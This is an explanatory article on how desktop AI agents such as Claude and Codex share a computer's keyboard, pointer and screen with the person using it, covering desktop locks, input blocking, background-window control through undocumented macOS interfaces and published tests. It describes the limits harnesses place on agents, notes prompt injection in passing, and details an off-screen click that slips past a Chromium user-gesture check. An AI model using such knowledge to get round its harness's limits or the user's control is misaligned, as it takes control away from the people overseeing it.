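# How desktop AI agents share the keyboard, pointer and screen with the person using the computer

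## How an agent comes to share a keyboard, pointer and screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by observing the screen and sending pointer and keyboard input. Such agents are useful because much software can't be operated any other way, such as internal company dashboards, design tools, hardware control panels and phone simulators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, both offer agents that work on a customer's own computer. The customer is often sitting at the computer while the agent works, which puts two operators on a desktop ordinarily designed for one at a time.

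### Observe, choose, deliver, observe again

The agent consists of a model, which takes in text and images and produces the next action, and a harness, the software around the model that captures the screen, carries out its actions and enforces limits. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers, the sample task is to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

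1. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model along with the person's request.
2. The model replies with an action, for instance a left click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top.
3. The harness turns that reply into a click that the operating system will accept, and performs it.
4. The harness captures the screen again, and the model picks its next action from the new picture.

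The cycle ends when the model returns plain text instead of another action request, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

The model does not control the machine directly; it writes requests that the application has to carry out. OpenAI's developer guide warns that the status "completed" on a request means only that the model has finished writing it. The model can choose actions that avoid disturbing the person, but it cannot hold back one it has already sent, so the harness or the operating system has to pause actions while the person types, block clicks outside a permitted window, and stop the agent.

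Screenshots from a modern display are larger than the model can use, so the harness also shrinks them. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's manual page for screen control in the terminal-based coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, where a 3456×2234-pixel capture is reduced to roughly 1372×887. The model gives its coordinates in the smaller picture, and the harness has to multiply them by about 2.5 to find the same spot in the full-size capture. A harness that gets this wrong clicks in the wrong place, which on a shared desktop may be the person's own window.

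Every round trip to the model takes time, so developers let the model specify several actions at once. Claude can return a batch (a click, then some typing, then a screenshot), which the harness runs in order, stopping at the first action that fails. OpenAI recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra instead write a short program that moves the pointer and presses keys through an automation library, and that can contain loops and conditions. Both methods let the agent do more between looks at the screen, but it then acts on an older picture. As a small precaution, OpenAI's sample code checks that a click falls on the permitted control, then checks again immediately before clicking in case the page has changed. When the screen is shared, such a change can come from the person at any moment, as well as from the applications.

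### What a desktop has only one of

An ordinary desktop has one pointer, one clipboard, one input focus (which decides which window receives typing) and one foreground window (the one on top that the person is working in). A person working alone hardly notices these limits because she does one thing at a time. An agent that works the way a person does also needs all four.

Keyboard focus is probably the most troublesome thing to share, because typed text doesn't specify where it should go. Anthropic's typing action contains only a string of characters, which goes to whatever has keyboard focus. In a batch of actions, that is whatever the preceding click selected.

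Suppose Maria is writing to a supplier: "The invoice is wrong, please hold the payment." She has typed "The invoice is" when an agent working on a spreadsheet in another window clicks on cell B7, which moves the keyboard focus there. Maria is looking at a printed invoice and keeps typing, so "wrong, please hold the payment" replaces the figure in B7. If she notices and clicks back into her email just before the agent types, the agent's "1450" lands in the middle of her sentence. These errors can happen even when Maria and the agent each take the right action for their own task.

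Clipboard conflicts are harder to notice. When an agent copies a column of figures, it replaces whatever the user last copied, and the user only finds out when pasting.

### How software presses keys and sees the screen

To click or type, the harness has to inject input, which means handing the operating system an event that stands for a key press or a mouse movement. On Windows, programs can do this with a function named SendInput. A Microsoft developer blog describes it as a backdoor into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use to report what the user has done. The description was part of a reply to a reader who wanted several applications to have the focus at once, each with a different user, and hoped to use part of SendInput without acquiring the focus. SendInput works at too low a level for that, because the focus determines where events go after SendInput has added them,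 as it does for a real keyboard.

According to Microsoft's reference page for SendInput, the events in a single call enter the input stream together, with none of the user's own keystrokes mixed in. If a harness sends its click in one call and its text in the next, the user can still act between the two, as Maria did when she clicked back into her email. The same page explains that Windows lets a program inject input only into applications at an equal or lower integrity level, which is a rank based on how far Windows trusts a running program. When this rule blocks a call, neither the return value nor the error code identifies the rule as the cause, so a harness is more reliable if it checks the screen again before treating a click as successful.

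When a third-party app tries to control a Mac through accessibility features, macOS shows an alert, and the person must then grant access in the Privacy & Security settings, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. Claude Code needs two permissions, Accessibility and Screen Recording, and so does Codex, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use* page in the Codex manual. Accessibility lets the agent click, type and navigate. Screen Recording lets it take the screenshots it uses to see what is on the screen and where to click.

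Besides taking screenshots, agents on macOS can read the accessibility tree, the structured list of a window's controls that screen readers rely on. Codex does this, according to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*. The tree can list a button by its name, such as "Save", while a screenshot contains only the button's pixels.

These permissions determine whether a program may click and view the screen, but they have no setting for when it may do so or for whether someone is in the middle of typing. That is understandable if, as MacStories believes, Apple made the accessibility tree mainly for screen readers and other assistive tools. Such software acts for the person using the computer, so it has no other user to interrupt. Finer limits, such as approval for one app at a time, have to come from the harness.

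### Four stages of control

An agent's control of a desktop goes through four stages: acquiring, holding, releasing and returning.

Acquiring covers everything before the first click, including system permissions, the person's consent to the use of particular apps and, in some products, a desktop lock, a marker that lets only one agent session control the machine at a time. Holding is the whole time the agent can deliver input, including the seconds when the model is working out its next action and nothing moves on the screen, which a person could easily mistake for the end of the task. Releasing means the agent's input stops because the task is complete, the person stopped it or something crashed. Returning means the person gets back a desktop in working order.

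An agent can give up control of the computer without returning it to its earlier state. Anthropic's toolset has separate actions for pressing and releasing the left mouse button, and another that holds a key down for up to 300 seconds. If a harness stops between the press and the release and does not clean up, the operating system may still register the button as down, and the person's next mouse movement could drag something across the screen. Windows that the agent hid or moved and did not restore are a milder form of the same problem.

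The stages can be interrupted. In a takeover, the person takes direct control of the environment the agent was working in. If she later wants the agent to continue, she returns control in a handback, and the agent resumes on a screen that may look quite different from the last one it saw.

### Why agents try other tools first

Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI treat the screen as a last resort. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there isn't one, it tries a browser, and it uses the screen only if neither will work, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. In Claude Code, the order is a connector, then a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), then the browser, then the screen. OpenAI likewise advises people to prefer a dedicated plugin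 or other structured link where the app has one.

The companies give speed and reliability as their reasons. Anthropic writes that pulling messages through a Slack connection takes seconds, whereas navigating Slack on the screen takes much longer and is more prone to error. Using the screen also costs more, because providers bill a model's input in units called tokens, and each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 of them. Thirty screenshots add about 30,000 to 54,000 tokens.

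The person can also often keep using the computer while the agent works, which may be the larger benefit. A request to Slack's servers doesn't move the pointer or take focus, so Maria can go on typing. A shell command usually doesn't interrupt her either, though it can change a file she has open. Whether browser work interrupts her depends on which browser the agent uses. Claude may use the one inside its own desktop app, which leaves Maria's browser free, or it may work in her Chrome. OpenAI advises people who want to keep browsing while Codex works to have Codex use a different browser.

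Other tools can also shorten the time an agent spends on the screen when a task does need it. *Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026) describes an agent that changes a setting in an app and sees nothing happen. If the agent has only the screen, it can look for a visible clue and try another click. If it can also read files and run commands, it can look in the app's log, repair the faulty configuration file, restart the process and return to the window only to check the result. Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt build Cua, a set of tools for this kind of agent, so they have an interest in the argument, but it seems sound. Agents then need the screen mostly for native apps, simulators and programs without a programming interface.

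### From virtual machines to people's own desktops

According to Bonacci and colleagues, the first desktop agents, from 2024, worked by foreground control. They used the real pointer and the current input focus, so anyone who ran one on a laptop had to wait until it finished. Developers therefore moved agents into virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, or into lighter containers, with one agent to each isolated desktop. This remained the common arrangement for roughly two years. On 23 March 2026, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced that Claude could operate subscribers' own machines. The launch was for the Mac only, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Use Your Mac While You're Away*, and Windows followed on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). OpenAI's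 *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) introduced background control to Codex on the Mac on 16 April. In background control, the agent operates a chosen window without moving the person's pointer, taking the focus or raising the window. Six days later the Cua team released Cua Driver, an open-source tool that does the same. Claude gained a background mode at the start of September, according to Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026).

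Developers now build three designs. In one, the agent takes the whole desktop for a turn, then gives it back. Codex worked this way on Windows when OpenAI added Windows support in May 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac* reports that Claude works this way on a Mac if the user chooses the "Full control" setting. It also reports that Claude's background mode was for macOS only at launch, so Claude presumably takes the whole desktop on Windows as well.

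In another design, the agent works in background windows while the person keeps the pointer and the focus. OpenAI builds this for Codex on the Mac, Anthropic has made it the default for Claude on macOS 15 or later, and Cua Driver offers it on macOS, Windows and Linux.

The remaining design gives the agent its own desktop session, which runs separately and has its own windows, pointer and focus. Microsoft builds this in two forms. In Agent Workspace, an experimental feature of Windows 11, each agent works under a separate Windows account on the person's machine (Maruccia, *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS*). Microsoft also offers a Cloud PC for the agent, a Windows desktop that runs in the company's data centres (Microsoft, *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026*, 2026; Hale, *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's sample set-up for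 developers also uses this design, with a virtual display inside a container, and Daytona and E2B supply hosted desktops that developers can connect to OpenAI's models.

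## First view: the agent takes the whole desktop and then gives it back

The simplest way for a person and an agent to share one desktop is to take turns. During its turn the agent has foreground control, and the person leaves the machine alone until it finishes.

The best argument for this design is that it works with practically every application, since the app only has to appear on the screen and accept clicks and keystrokes. When Claude's screen control launched in March 2026, VentureBeat called it the most flexible of Claude's methods because it can in theory work with any application, but also the slowest and most fragile. Even with Anthropic's newer background mode, some tasks still require Claude to take over the full screen, and Anthropic says Claude asks permission the first time this happens in each session.

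Taking turns also makes it clear who is acting. If the agent has the machine from 2:10 to 2:14 and Maria keeps her hands off it, then any change to her spreadsheet in that time is the agent's work. Without turns, this is hard to establish afterwards. A user quoted by VentureBeat asked how an investigator could tell the agent's actions from the person's when both use the same mouse, keyboard and screen. A log of when each turn began and ended would help.

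Finally, if only one party types at a time, Maria's half-finished sentence can't end up in cell B7. But something has to keep her off the keyboard during the agent's turn, and products differ a good deal in how strictly they do this.

### One turn in Claude Code

Anthropic added screen control to the terminal version of Claude Code at the start of April 2026, a week after adding it to the desktop app, and has documented it in some detail. A turn here means everything Claude does from receiving a person's message to finishing its reply. Suppose a developer, Tom, types one of Anthropic's sample requests: build a small app called MenuBarStats, open its preferences window, and check that a slider there updates its label.

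Claude first compiles the app with shell commands, which don't involve the screen, so Tom can keep working. Before Claude can operate the new app, Tom has to approve it at a prompt in the terminal, which also shows how many other apps Claude Code will hide while Claude uses it.

The session takes the desktop lock when it first acts on the screen. If another Claude session already holds the lock, the action fails with an error naming that session, and Tom has to exit that other session before he can continue.

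A macOS notification then appears: "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop." Tom gets a new one for every request that needs the screen, including follow-ups. Anthropic mentions no countdown before the agent starts. Starting without one could be awkward, because compiling takes time and Tom may be halfway through an email when Claude first needs the screen.

Claude Code also hides the other visible apps, so that Claude interacts only with the ones Tom approved. Hidden apps on a Mac keep running, but their windows leave the screen, so a misplaced click has fewer windows to land in and the screenshots contain less of Tom's private material. Hiding the apps probably also helps Tom notice that Claude is using the desktop, because he could overlook a notification in the corner of the screen but will notice when his email disappears.

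The terminal is the exception and stays on the screen so that Tom can follow what Claude is doing, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots. Otherwise the screenshots would include the model's earlier output and any questions for Tom, and the model might treat them as part of the task. Anthropic lists this exclusion among its safety measures. Leaving the terminal out also means the model works from a picture that differs from the real screen. If the terminal covers part of the app, the harness has to make sure that a click meant for the app doesn't land on the terminal.

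Claude opens the preferences window, drags the slider, looks at the label and reports the result. At the end of the turn, Claude Code brings the hidden apps back and sends Tom a second notification to say that Claude is done. The terminal version always brings the apps back, but the desktop app has a setting for this, "Unhide apps when Claude finishes", according to Anthropic's *Desktop application*. If a person switches it off, most of the windows are still hidden when they get the keyboard back.

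The terminal version may not keep working this way. Its current manual still describes the takeover and doesn't mention a background mode, which is now the default in Claude's desktop app on newer versions of macOS. But Anthropic writes that the two versions share a computer-use engine, so the terminal version may well get a background mode too, or may already have one that the manual doesn't yet cover.

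### What the lock keeps out

The lock is a file that records which session controls the machine. Other Claude sessions check for it before they act. Developers often run several sessions at once, and without the lock, two agents sharing one pointer would get in each other's way, as Maria and her agent did.

This kind of lock only stops programs that check for it. Codex presumably doesn't check for a file that Anthropic's software created, so Tom could probably have a Claude session and a Codex session working on the same screen at once. The lock doesn't stop Tom from using the computer either; Claude Code only asks him not to. If he moves the mouse in the middle of a turn, his movements will mix with the agent's. Anthropic also describes nothing that keeps his keystrokes from reaching the apps, except for the Esc key, which Claude Code intercepts as a stop signal.

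The lock also lasts much longer than the turn. In June 2026 Anthropic described a lock that a session held while computer use was active and released when the person stopped it. According to the current manual, a session keeps the lock until it exits, even after the task is complete or Tom has pressed Esc. The software may have changed, or the manual may only describe it more accurately. Either way, if Tom leaves his terminal open overnight, no other Claude session can use the screen until he closes it.

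Anthropic gives no reason for holding the lock so long. One benefit is that when Tom sends a follow-up request, no other Claude session will have clicked through the app in the meantime. The drawback is that people can no longer tell from the lock whether an agent is using the machine right now. A status light that came on whenever the lock existed would be on for most of the day, including when Tom has his desktop to himself.

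### Earlier software that did shut the person out

Companies automated office work on Windows long before language models could read a screen. Their tools run scripts, often called software robots, that click and type through a fixed series of steps. In attended automation, the script runs on an employee's computer while she sits at it. A stray keystroke from her can disrupt the script, so several of these tools can switch off her keyboard and mouse while it runs.

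Windows has a function for this purpose, BlockInput. According to Microsoft, it stops keyboard and mouse events from reaching applications. During the block, pressing a physical key doesn't even change the system's record of which keys are down. Only the thread that called BlockInput (a thread is a single strand of running code within a program) can change that record, using SendInput, the function for injecting input. Only that thread can call BlockInput again to lift the block. If a second program tries to block input in the meantime, its call fails. BlockInput therefore gives one program much firmer control of the keyboard and mouse than Claude Code's lock file does.

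Windows lifts the block itself if the blocking thread exits unexpectedly, if the person presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, or if Windows displays a message about a serious system error, such as a failed device. This works well when the program crashes but less well when it hangs, because a stuck thread hasn't exited and the block stays in place. An employee who doesn't know about Ctrl+Alt+Del would reasonably conclude that her computer had frozen.

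The makers of office-automation tools have added their own ways to end the block. Automate, a tool from the software company HelpSystems, restores input when the task completes. HelpSystems' *Input* describes the typical use as blocking input before a series of clicks and keystrokes and unblocking it afterward. In the current tool from UiPath, a large maker of software robots, the developer puts the sensitive steps inside a container, and the block lasts while those steps run. The developer can block the keyboard, the mouse or both, and can choose a hotkey that ends the block early. The developer can also disable automatic unblocking, in which case the person stays locked out after the steps finish until the script unblocks input or she ends the block herself.

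Two rules in UiPath's older version of the tool seem to come from experience. Once the person presses the hotkey, the robot can't block her input again during that run. The hotkey also works while other keys are down, because a robot that has hung may be sending keys continuously. UiPath's *Block User Input* describes the hotkey as a safeguard for developers, who might otherwise block their own input and be unable to stop their script.

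Blocking also has gaps. UiPath can't block some touchpad and touchscreen gestures because they reach Windows as software events, as the robot's clicks do. It may also be unable to block input to an application that runs with higher privileges than the robot. For a similar reason, the "Block input" action in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation tool, needs administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Mouse and keyboard actions*.

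It isn't clear how dependable BlockInput is today. LibreAutomate's *Class inputBlocker*, the manual page for a Windows scripting library, says without qualification that the function doesn't work on current versions of Windows. AutoIt's *BlockInput*, from another scripting tool, says it works on Windows Vista and later if the script has administrator rights. LibreAutomate's developers may have been thinking of programs without those rights.

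Some scripting tools block the person's input only for an instant. AutoHotkey can ignore her keyboard and mouse during a single scripted click or pointer movement. LibreAutomate holds back the keys she presses while a script is typing and sends them on afterwards. That delay would keep the agent's "1450" from landing in the middle of one of Maria's words, but her delayed letters go to whatever has the focus by then, which may be the spreadsheet.

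An AI agent could use the same methods, but blocking the person's input for a whole turn seems a bad idea. A robot's script is fixed and usually tested, so the employee loses little by being locked out for a few seconds. An AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, and it can misread the screen or follow a prompt injection (text or images made to act as instructions to the agent). Many people who see an agent about to send the wrong email will grab the mouse before they remember any shortcut, and a full block would make that useless. The agent would also need administrator rights to impose such a block reliably, which is a lot of power to grant just to prevent interruptions. Claude Code's weaker exclusion is probably better when someone is at the desk, though it depends on the person not typing while the agent does.

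### The person has to wait

The main objection to taking turns is that the person can't use her computer during the agent's turn. 9to5Mac considers computer use a lot less helpful when it means handing over the cursor. Codex on Windows had the same limit in June, when Vaughan (2026) explained in *Codex Computer Use on Windows* that the agent works from a capture of the visible screen and so needs the display to itself. Hiding the other apps makes the wait worse, because the person can't even read her email. If she could do a job in two minutes and the agent takes five, she loses three minutes by delegating it, unless she has something to do away from the screen.

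On the Mac, developers have largely accepted the objection. Codex and Claude work in background windows there, and so does Google's Gemini app, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*. Claude still sometimes needs the full screen, though Android Authority expects this to be rare. Claude asks permission only once per session, so a person who agrees at ten o'clock may be surprised by a second takeover at eleven, although Claude generally waits if she is typing.

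Defenders of taking turns can reply that the turns are short. Agents try connectors and shell commands before they use the screen, so a half-hour task may need the display for only a small part of that time, as with Tom's app. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how long turns last. If we assume each round of looking and acting takes five seconds, a task of thirty rounds keeps Maria from her computer for two and a half minutes, which many people would accept. Three hundred rounds would take twenty-five minutes, and she would want a different design.

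A better reply is that often nobody is at the desk. Anthropic launched screen control the week after it introduced Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone, and VentureBeat described Claude operating the Mac while its owner is away. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reports that OpenAI likewise promoted Codex on Windows as something people could keep steering from their phones. Vaughan regards this remote control as the intended way to use it on Windows. If Maria is on a train, she loses no working time to a takeover, and having the agent work in background windows would help her very little.

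Maria does have to trust the agent to work unattended. John Voorhees of MacStories tried Dispatch on the day Anthropic launched screen control, and VentureBeat lists six tasks that worked and six that failed. He concluded that it wasn't yet good enough to rely on away from the desk. His test is a poor guide to current agents, because the models have changed since March and some of his tasks didn't depend on screen control. One failed because of an authorization error in a to-do app. But the test does illustrate the weakness of relying on the user being away. When the agent gets stuck, nobody is at the screen to help, and Maria may come home to an unfinished job.

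An owner who walks away also leaves a working desktop unattended. Anthropic says Claude needs the computer to be awake with the Claude app open, so in a shared office anyone walking past could read the screen or touch the keyboard. In May 2026, OpenAI described an optional feature for Codex on the Mac, called locked use, that addresses this. When a task needs an app after the Mac has locked, Codex unlocks the machine temporarily, covers every display and blocks local use. If it detects input from the keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the owner has unlocked it by hand. A colleague who presses a key can therefore interrupt the task but can't type into it. BlockInput, by comparison, discards what the person types and lets the script continue.

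## Second view: the agent works in background windows

Developers build background control so that the person can keep working while the agent does. OpenAI introduced it in Codex in April 2026 and promised that several agents could work on a Mac in parallel "without interfering with your own work in other apps". Anthropic now makes much the same promise on macOS 15 or later, where Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard to the person.

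This makes an agent's slowness much less of a problem. Maria lost three minutes by delegating the two-minute job under a takeover, but now she saves two. The gain is larger for long jobs. A MacStories reviewer tried Codex the day after the launch and dealt with email while it collected updates from Slack, a social media app and a news reader. A second job, installing and testing dozens of automations in Apple's Shortcuts app, was still running after six hours, and hardly anyone would give up a laptop for that long during a working day.

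Francesco Bonacci, one of Cua Driver's developers, has seen many agent products fail since 2024. He thinks the main reason is that desktop input assumes one cursor and one keyboard for one focused window. His team recommended virtual machines for this reason until 2026. In *Inside macOS window internals* (2026), Bonacci describes how he now has Claude Code test an app, fix it and test it again while he types in his editor.

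### An address for every action

Background control works by specifying a target for each action, whereas an ordinary keystroke goes to whichever window has focus. According to Cua, an agent using Cua Driver can specify the target window for a click or keystroke, and the driver rejects the action before sending anything if the target is malformed or ambiguous. The agent's "1450" therefore goes to the spreadsheet even though Maria has just clicked back into her email.

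The address only helps if the app accepts input delivered that way, and apps vary a lot. Cua Driver therefore offers several methods, and the agent is supposed to start with the one that disturbs the person least:

1. The agent picks a named control from the accessibility tree, such as a "Save" button, and asks the app to press it. The app carries out the button's function itself, so neither the pointer nor the focus has to move.
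2. If the tree doesn't list the control, the agent picks a point in a screenshot of that one window, and the driver sends a click to the window at those coordinates.
3. If that fails too, the driver raises the window, delivers the input and puts the previous app back in front. Bonacci and colleagues write that this takes a few milliseconds.

An agent can also act on the elements of a web page through the browser's own control interface, which doesn't need the focus. This method also has gaps. According to Cua's *Drive a browser*, answering a page's pop-up dialog on Linux still requires the browser to be in the foreground.

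After each action, the driver reports whether it could confirm an effect, and it may recommend a method to try next. It can confirm only accessibility actions, because those let it read back the control's new value. Many desktop apps, including Slack and Notion, use Electron, a framework that packages a web page with a browser engine. However, these apps sometimes return the new value without having applied it, so Cua reports their results as unverifiable, and the agent has to look at the window again.

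The driver leaves the choice of method to the model, so a careless model could raise windows more often than it needs to. A harness can limit this. Hermes Agent, a Nous Research agent that uses Cua Driver, keeps separate approvals for background and foreground actions, so allowing background clicks doesn't also allow the agent to take the foreground. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Alibaba that follows the same order of methods and coordinates with the user before foreground input. Both approaches seem better than treating foreground input as a technical detail, since it's the step the person will notice.

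Codex also starts with the accessibility tree and falls back on screenshots and coordinates, according to MacStories. The feature grew out of Sky, a Mac app that OpenAI acquired along with its team. Zhou and colleagues point out that OpenAI has kept the software largely closed. The detailed accounts of how background clicks work on a Mac come from outside developers who set out to reproduce the feature.

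### How a click reaches a background window on a Mac

The usual macOS function for sending a click adds it to the stream of events from the physical mouse, so the pointer jumps to the place of the click. Another function, postToPid, sends the click to a single process (a running program) without moving the pointer. Bonacci found that this worked in everything except Chrome, which discards clicks that lack certain details of a real mouse click.

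Bringing Chrome to the front first could get around this, but it takes focus away from the person. If the window is in another Space (a macOS virtual desktop), bringing it forward can also switch the whole screen to that Space.

Bonacci's solution works because macOS activates an app in two separate steps. It notifies the app that it is now active for input, and it has the window system raise the app's window. Cua Driver performs only the first step, using SkyLight, an undocumented Apple framework that the macOS window system relies on. Bonacci copied the method from yabai, a program that arranges windows on the Mac and has used the method for years.

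The driver then sends the click through SkyLight's own version of postToPid. Chrome accepts clicks that arrive this way. Bonacci doesn't fully understand why, but his best guess is that SkyLight marks the event as coming from a trusted source.

Chromium, the browser engine inside Chrome and Electron apps, lets a click start a video or open a full-screen view only if it has recently registered a genuine gesture from the user. The driver therefore clicks first at (−1, −1), which is outside every window. Chromium discards that click but still counts it as a gesture, and the driver sends the intended click a few milliseconds later.

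Typing was easier, because ordinary postToPid is enough for keystrokes. Reading the screen was harder than Bonacci expected, because Electron apps stop updating their accessibility trees when another window covers them. Cua Driver uses another private function to keep the trees current.

A second developer, Bridge, disputes part of this account. *macOS can support two cursors at the same time* reports that the SkyLight method was unstable in Bridge's tests and that ordinary postToPid can also deliver the clicks once the target window is active. Bridge activates the window by sending an internal activation message and then a click at its centre. The first click on an inactive Mac window usually only activates it, so this click shouldn't press anything, but an app that behaves differently would receive it as a real click.

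Bridge also intercepts the message that would notify the person's app that it is no longer active. This addresses a possible source of interference in Bonacci's method, which sends one of its two activation messages to the app that was in front, normally the one the person is using.

Both developers' methods depend on undocumented parts of macOS. Bridge avoids SkyLight, but it fills in undocumented fields, recognises focus messages by undocumented numbers and, by its own account, may even rely on bugs. Two teams made background clicks work by different routes, which is fairly good evidence that macOS permits them today, but not that Apple intends to keep permitting them.

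Some ordinary actions still go wrong. When the agent right-clicks by coordinates on a web page in Chrome, the page receives a left click, according to Cua's *Troubleshoot*. This could be worse than a failed click, because an agent trying to open a link's menu might follow the link instead. Cua's *Known limits* attributes the problem to a Chromium filter that affects every way of sending artificial clicks on macOS. In minimized windows, the Return, Space and Tab keys do nothing, so the agent has to set a field's value directly or press a button by name.

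OpenAI's promise covers only the person's work in *other* apps. Keystrokes sent with postToPid go to a process, and one process can own many windows. If Maria writes her email in one Chrome window while the agent fills in a web form in another, sending the agent's keystrokes to the Chrome process may not be enough to keep them separate from hers. This is probably one reason OpenAI advises giving Codex a separate browser.

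### Windows and Linux

Bonacci and colleagues claim that Cua Driver works the same way on Windows and Linux as on the Mac, and they have called it stable on both since version 0.8. The claim is best supported for accessibility actions. An agent can have an app press one of its own buttons through the UI Automation system on Windows or its Linux counterpart, AT-SPI. Neither requires the keyboard or the pointer.

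For other input on Windows, Cua lists window messages, which go to a specific window. For the same driver, the Hermes manual lists SendInput as well as PostMessage (the function that sends window messages) and says neither takes the focus.

If the driver uses SendInput in the background, the promise of no interference fails, because the agent's keystrokes go to whichever window has the focus, just as Maria's do. If the agent leaves the focus alone, its "1450" lands in her email. If the harness first moves the focus to the spreadsheet, the number goes to the right place, but Maria's next few letters may go there too. Mouse events also interfere, because SendInput moves the same pointer that Maria is using.

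Cua's list is more credible because Cua makes the driver. The Hermes table may include the foreground method or describe an older version. Anyone choosing a tool for Windows should find out which function it uses for typing, because the phrase "no focus steal" doesn't identify it.

The larger companies haven't matched Cua on Windows. Codex launched there without a background mode, as The Tech Outlook reported, and Claude's background mode began on the Mac only. They may simply have put the Mac first, but their caution is a reason to test Cua's claim on the apps one uses. Apps that run with administrator rights are a known exception, because an agent with ordinary rights can't even read the list of controls in their windows, according to the Hermes manual.

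On Linux, background input depends on the display system. On X11, the older system, Cua Driver sends input to a particular window, though Cua notes that some apps reject artificial events sent in the background. The Hermes manual instead lists XTest, an X11 extension that produces events as if they came from the physical keyboard and mouse. XTest therefore has the same problem as SendInput.

On Wayland, the newer display system, a program called the compositor draws the windows and controls which one receives keyboard input. Cua Driver can't redirect keystrokes to a window just by knowing where it is, so it refuses to send raw keystrokes to background windows on Wayland, because they could go to the wrong app. The agent can still fill in a text field through AT-SPI if the app supports it, or the person can run the app through a compatibility layer for X11 programs. The Hermes manual claims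 the same result on every platform, which is hard to reconcile with Cua's own list of refusals.

### Several cursors, one keyboard

People watching a background agent often see a second cursor move across the screen. In Codex, it wiggles while the model is thinking and takes its colour from the desktop wallpaper. Cua Driver draws a differently coloured cursor for each agent. These cursors are only displays, and Bridge calls the second cursor "visual theater". The clicks arrive by the routes described above whether or not the software draws a cursor.

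On X11, Cua Driver draws the agent's cursor in a full-screen window that stays on top of everything else. If the session ends badly, that window can remain and block input to the whole desktop, so Hermes turns the cursor off by default on X11. Hermes also turns it off by default on the Mac, where drawing it uses processor time even when the agent is idle.

Several agents can work at once because each has its own windows, regardless of the number of cursors. Bonacci and colleagues give each agent a session identifier, which the driver uses to link that agent's actions and recording. They recommend against assigning the same window to more than one agent. The agents still share one screen, keyboard and focus, so the driver carries out their native input one action at a time.

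The agents lose little time waiting in line. According to the Hermes manual, an accessibility action on a Mac takes about 5 to 20 milliseconds. If each agent takes five seconds to choose its next action, ten agents would occupy the driver for at most 0.2 seconds in every five.

Even in separate windows, though, Maria and the agent share the clipboard, which OpenAI lists among the things Codex may interact with. Two agents in different windows can also change the same file. Anthropic notes that if Claude clicks a link in an email app, the link may open in Chrome even though the person never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the new Chrome window but can't stop the window from opening, and it could well appear on top of whatever Maria is doing.

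### What the tests measure

Cua has published the most detailed evidence that background input doesn't disturb the person using the computer. Bonacci and colleagues describe more than 500 checks on Windows, macOS and three Linux set-ups: X11, Sway on Wayland and GNOME on Wayland. Each check combines an action, such as a click or a scroll, with a method and a type of app. The checks run on small apps that the team built for them.

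To pass a test, the test software must verify independently that the app's state changed, even if the driver reports success. In a background check, it must also verify that the focus, window order, real pointer and foreground app stayed the same. This standard is sensible because it covers most of what a person would notice.

A correct refusal also counts as a pass. If the driver can't deliver a keystroke in the background on Wayland, reports this and leaves the desktop undisturbed, it passes that check. That's reasonable for a test meant to catch faults in new releases, because refusing is the right behaviour in that case. But 500 passes wouldn't mean that 500 actions work in the background, and the total doesn't show how many are refusals.

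The evidence also comes from the developer. H Company helped look for gaps in the checks, but it uses Cua Driver in its products. The test apps are probably simpler than Excel or Photoshop, and the checks cover single actions rather than an afternoon of shared work. Cua seems aware of the limits. It advises people to watch their own window, focus and pointer during its introductory exercise, in which an agent operates a calculator, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent stayed in the background.

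Zhou and colleagues tested several models on four tasks in real apps on a Mac: reasoning about a workbook, filling in a PDF form, researching products that fit a diet, and comparing hotels. On the Mac, their harness uses an unmodified copy of Cua Driver and requires the model to name the app, window or browser tab to observe or operate. They ran each task up to three times, and their results table uses the first run.

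GPT-6 Astra completed all four tasks, averaging 34.5 steps and an estimated $18.29 per task. Claude Opus 5 completed three, averaging 52.3 steps and $17.12 per task. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max also completed three, at $1.49 per task. Each model ran each task only once, so a difference of one task could easily be luck. Still, the results suggest that current models can finish fairly long jobs through a driver designed for background input.

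The results table lists steps, output, cost and completion, but not how often the focus moved or how often the agent raised a window or asked permission to do so. It therefore doesn't show how much a run disturbed the user. Measuring that would require a person, or a program standing in for one, to type and click in another app during the run.

One case shows that a model can fail to use the design. The task concerned an Amazon page, but a page from the shopping site Taobao was in the foreground. GPT-6 Astra captured the Amazon page directly, while Qwen3.8-Max captured the Taobao page first and then had to switch. In daily use, the foreground page would often be the person's own, so a model that made this mistake would capture material unrelated to its task.

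### Undocumented interfaces and apps that need the foreground

The Hermes manual warns that Apple can change the SkyLight functions in any macOS update. Such a change could stop an agent's background clicks from working, and the person could do little except wait for a new version of the driver. Google could also close the gap in Chromium that the off-screen click exploits. It would have good reason to, because the check exists to keep web pages from opening windows or filling the screen without a real action by the user.

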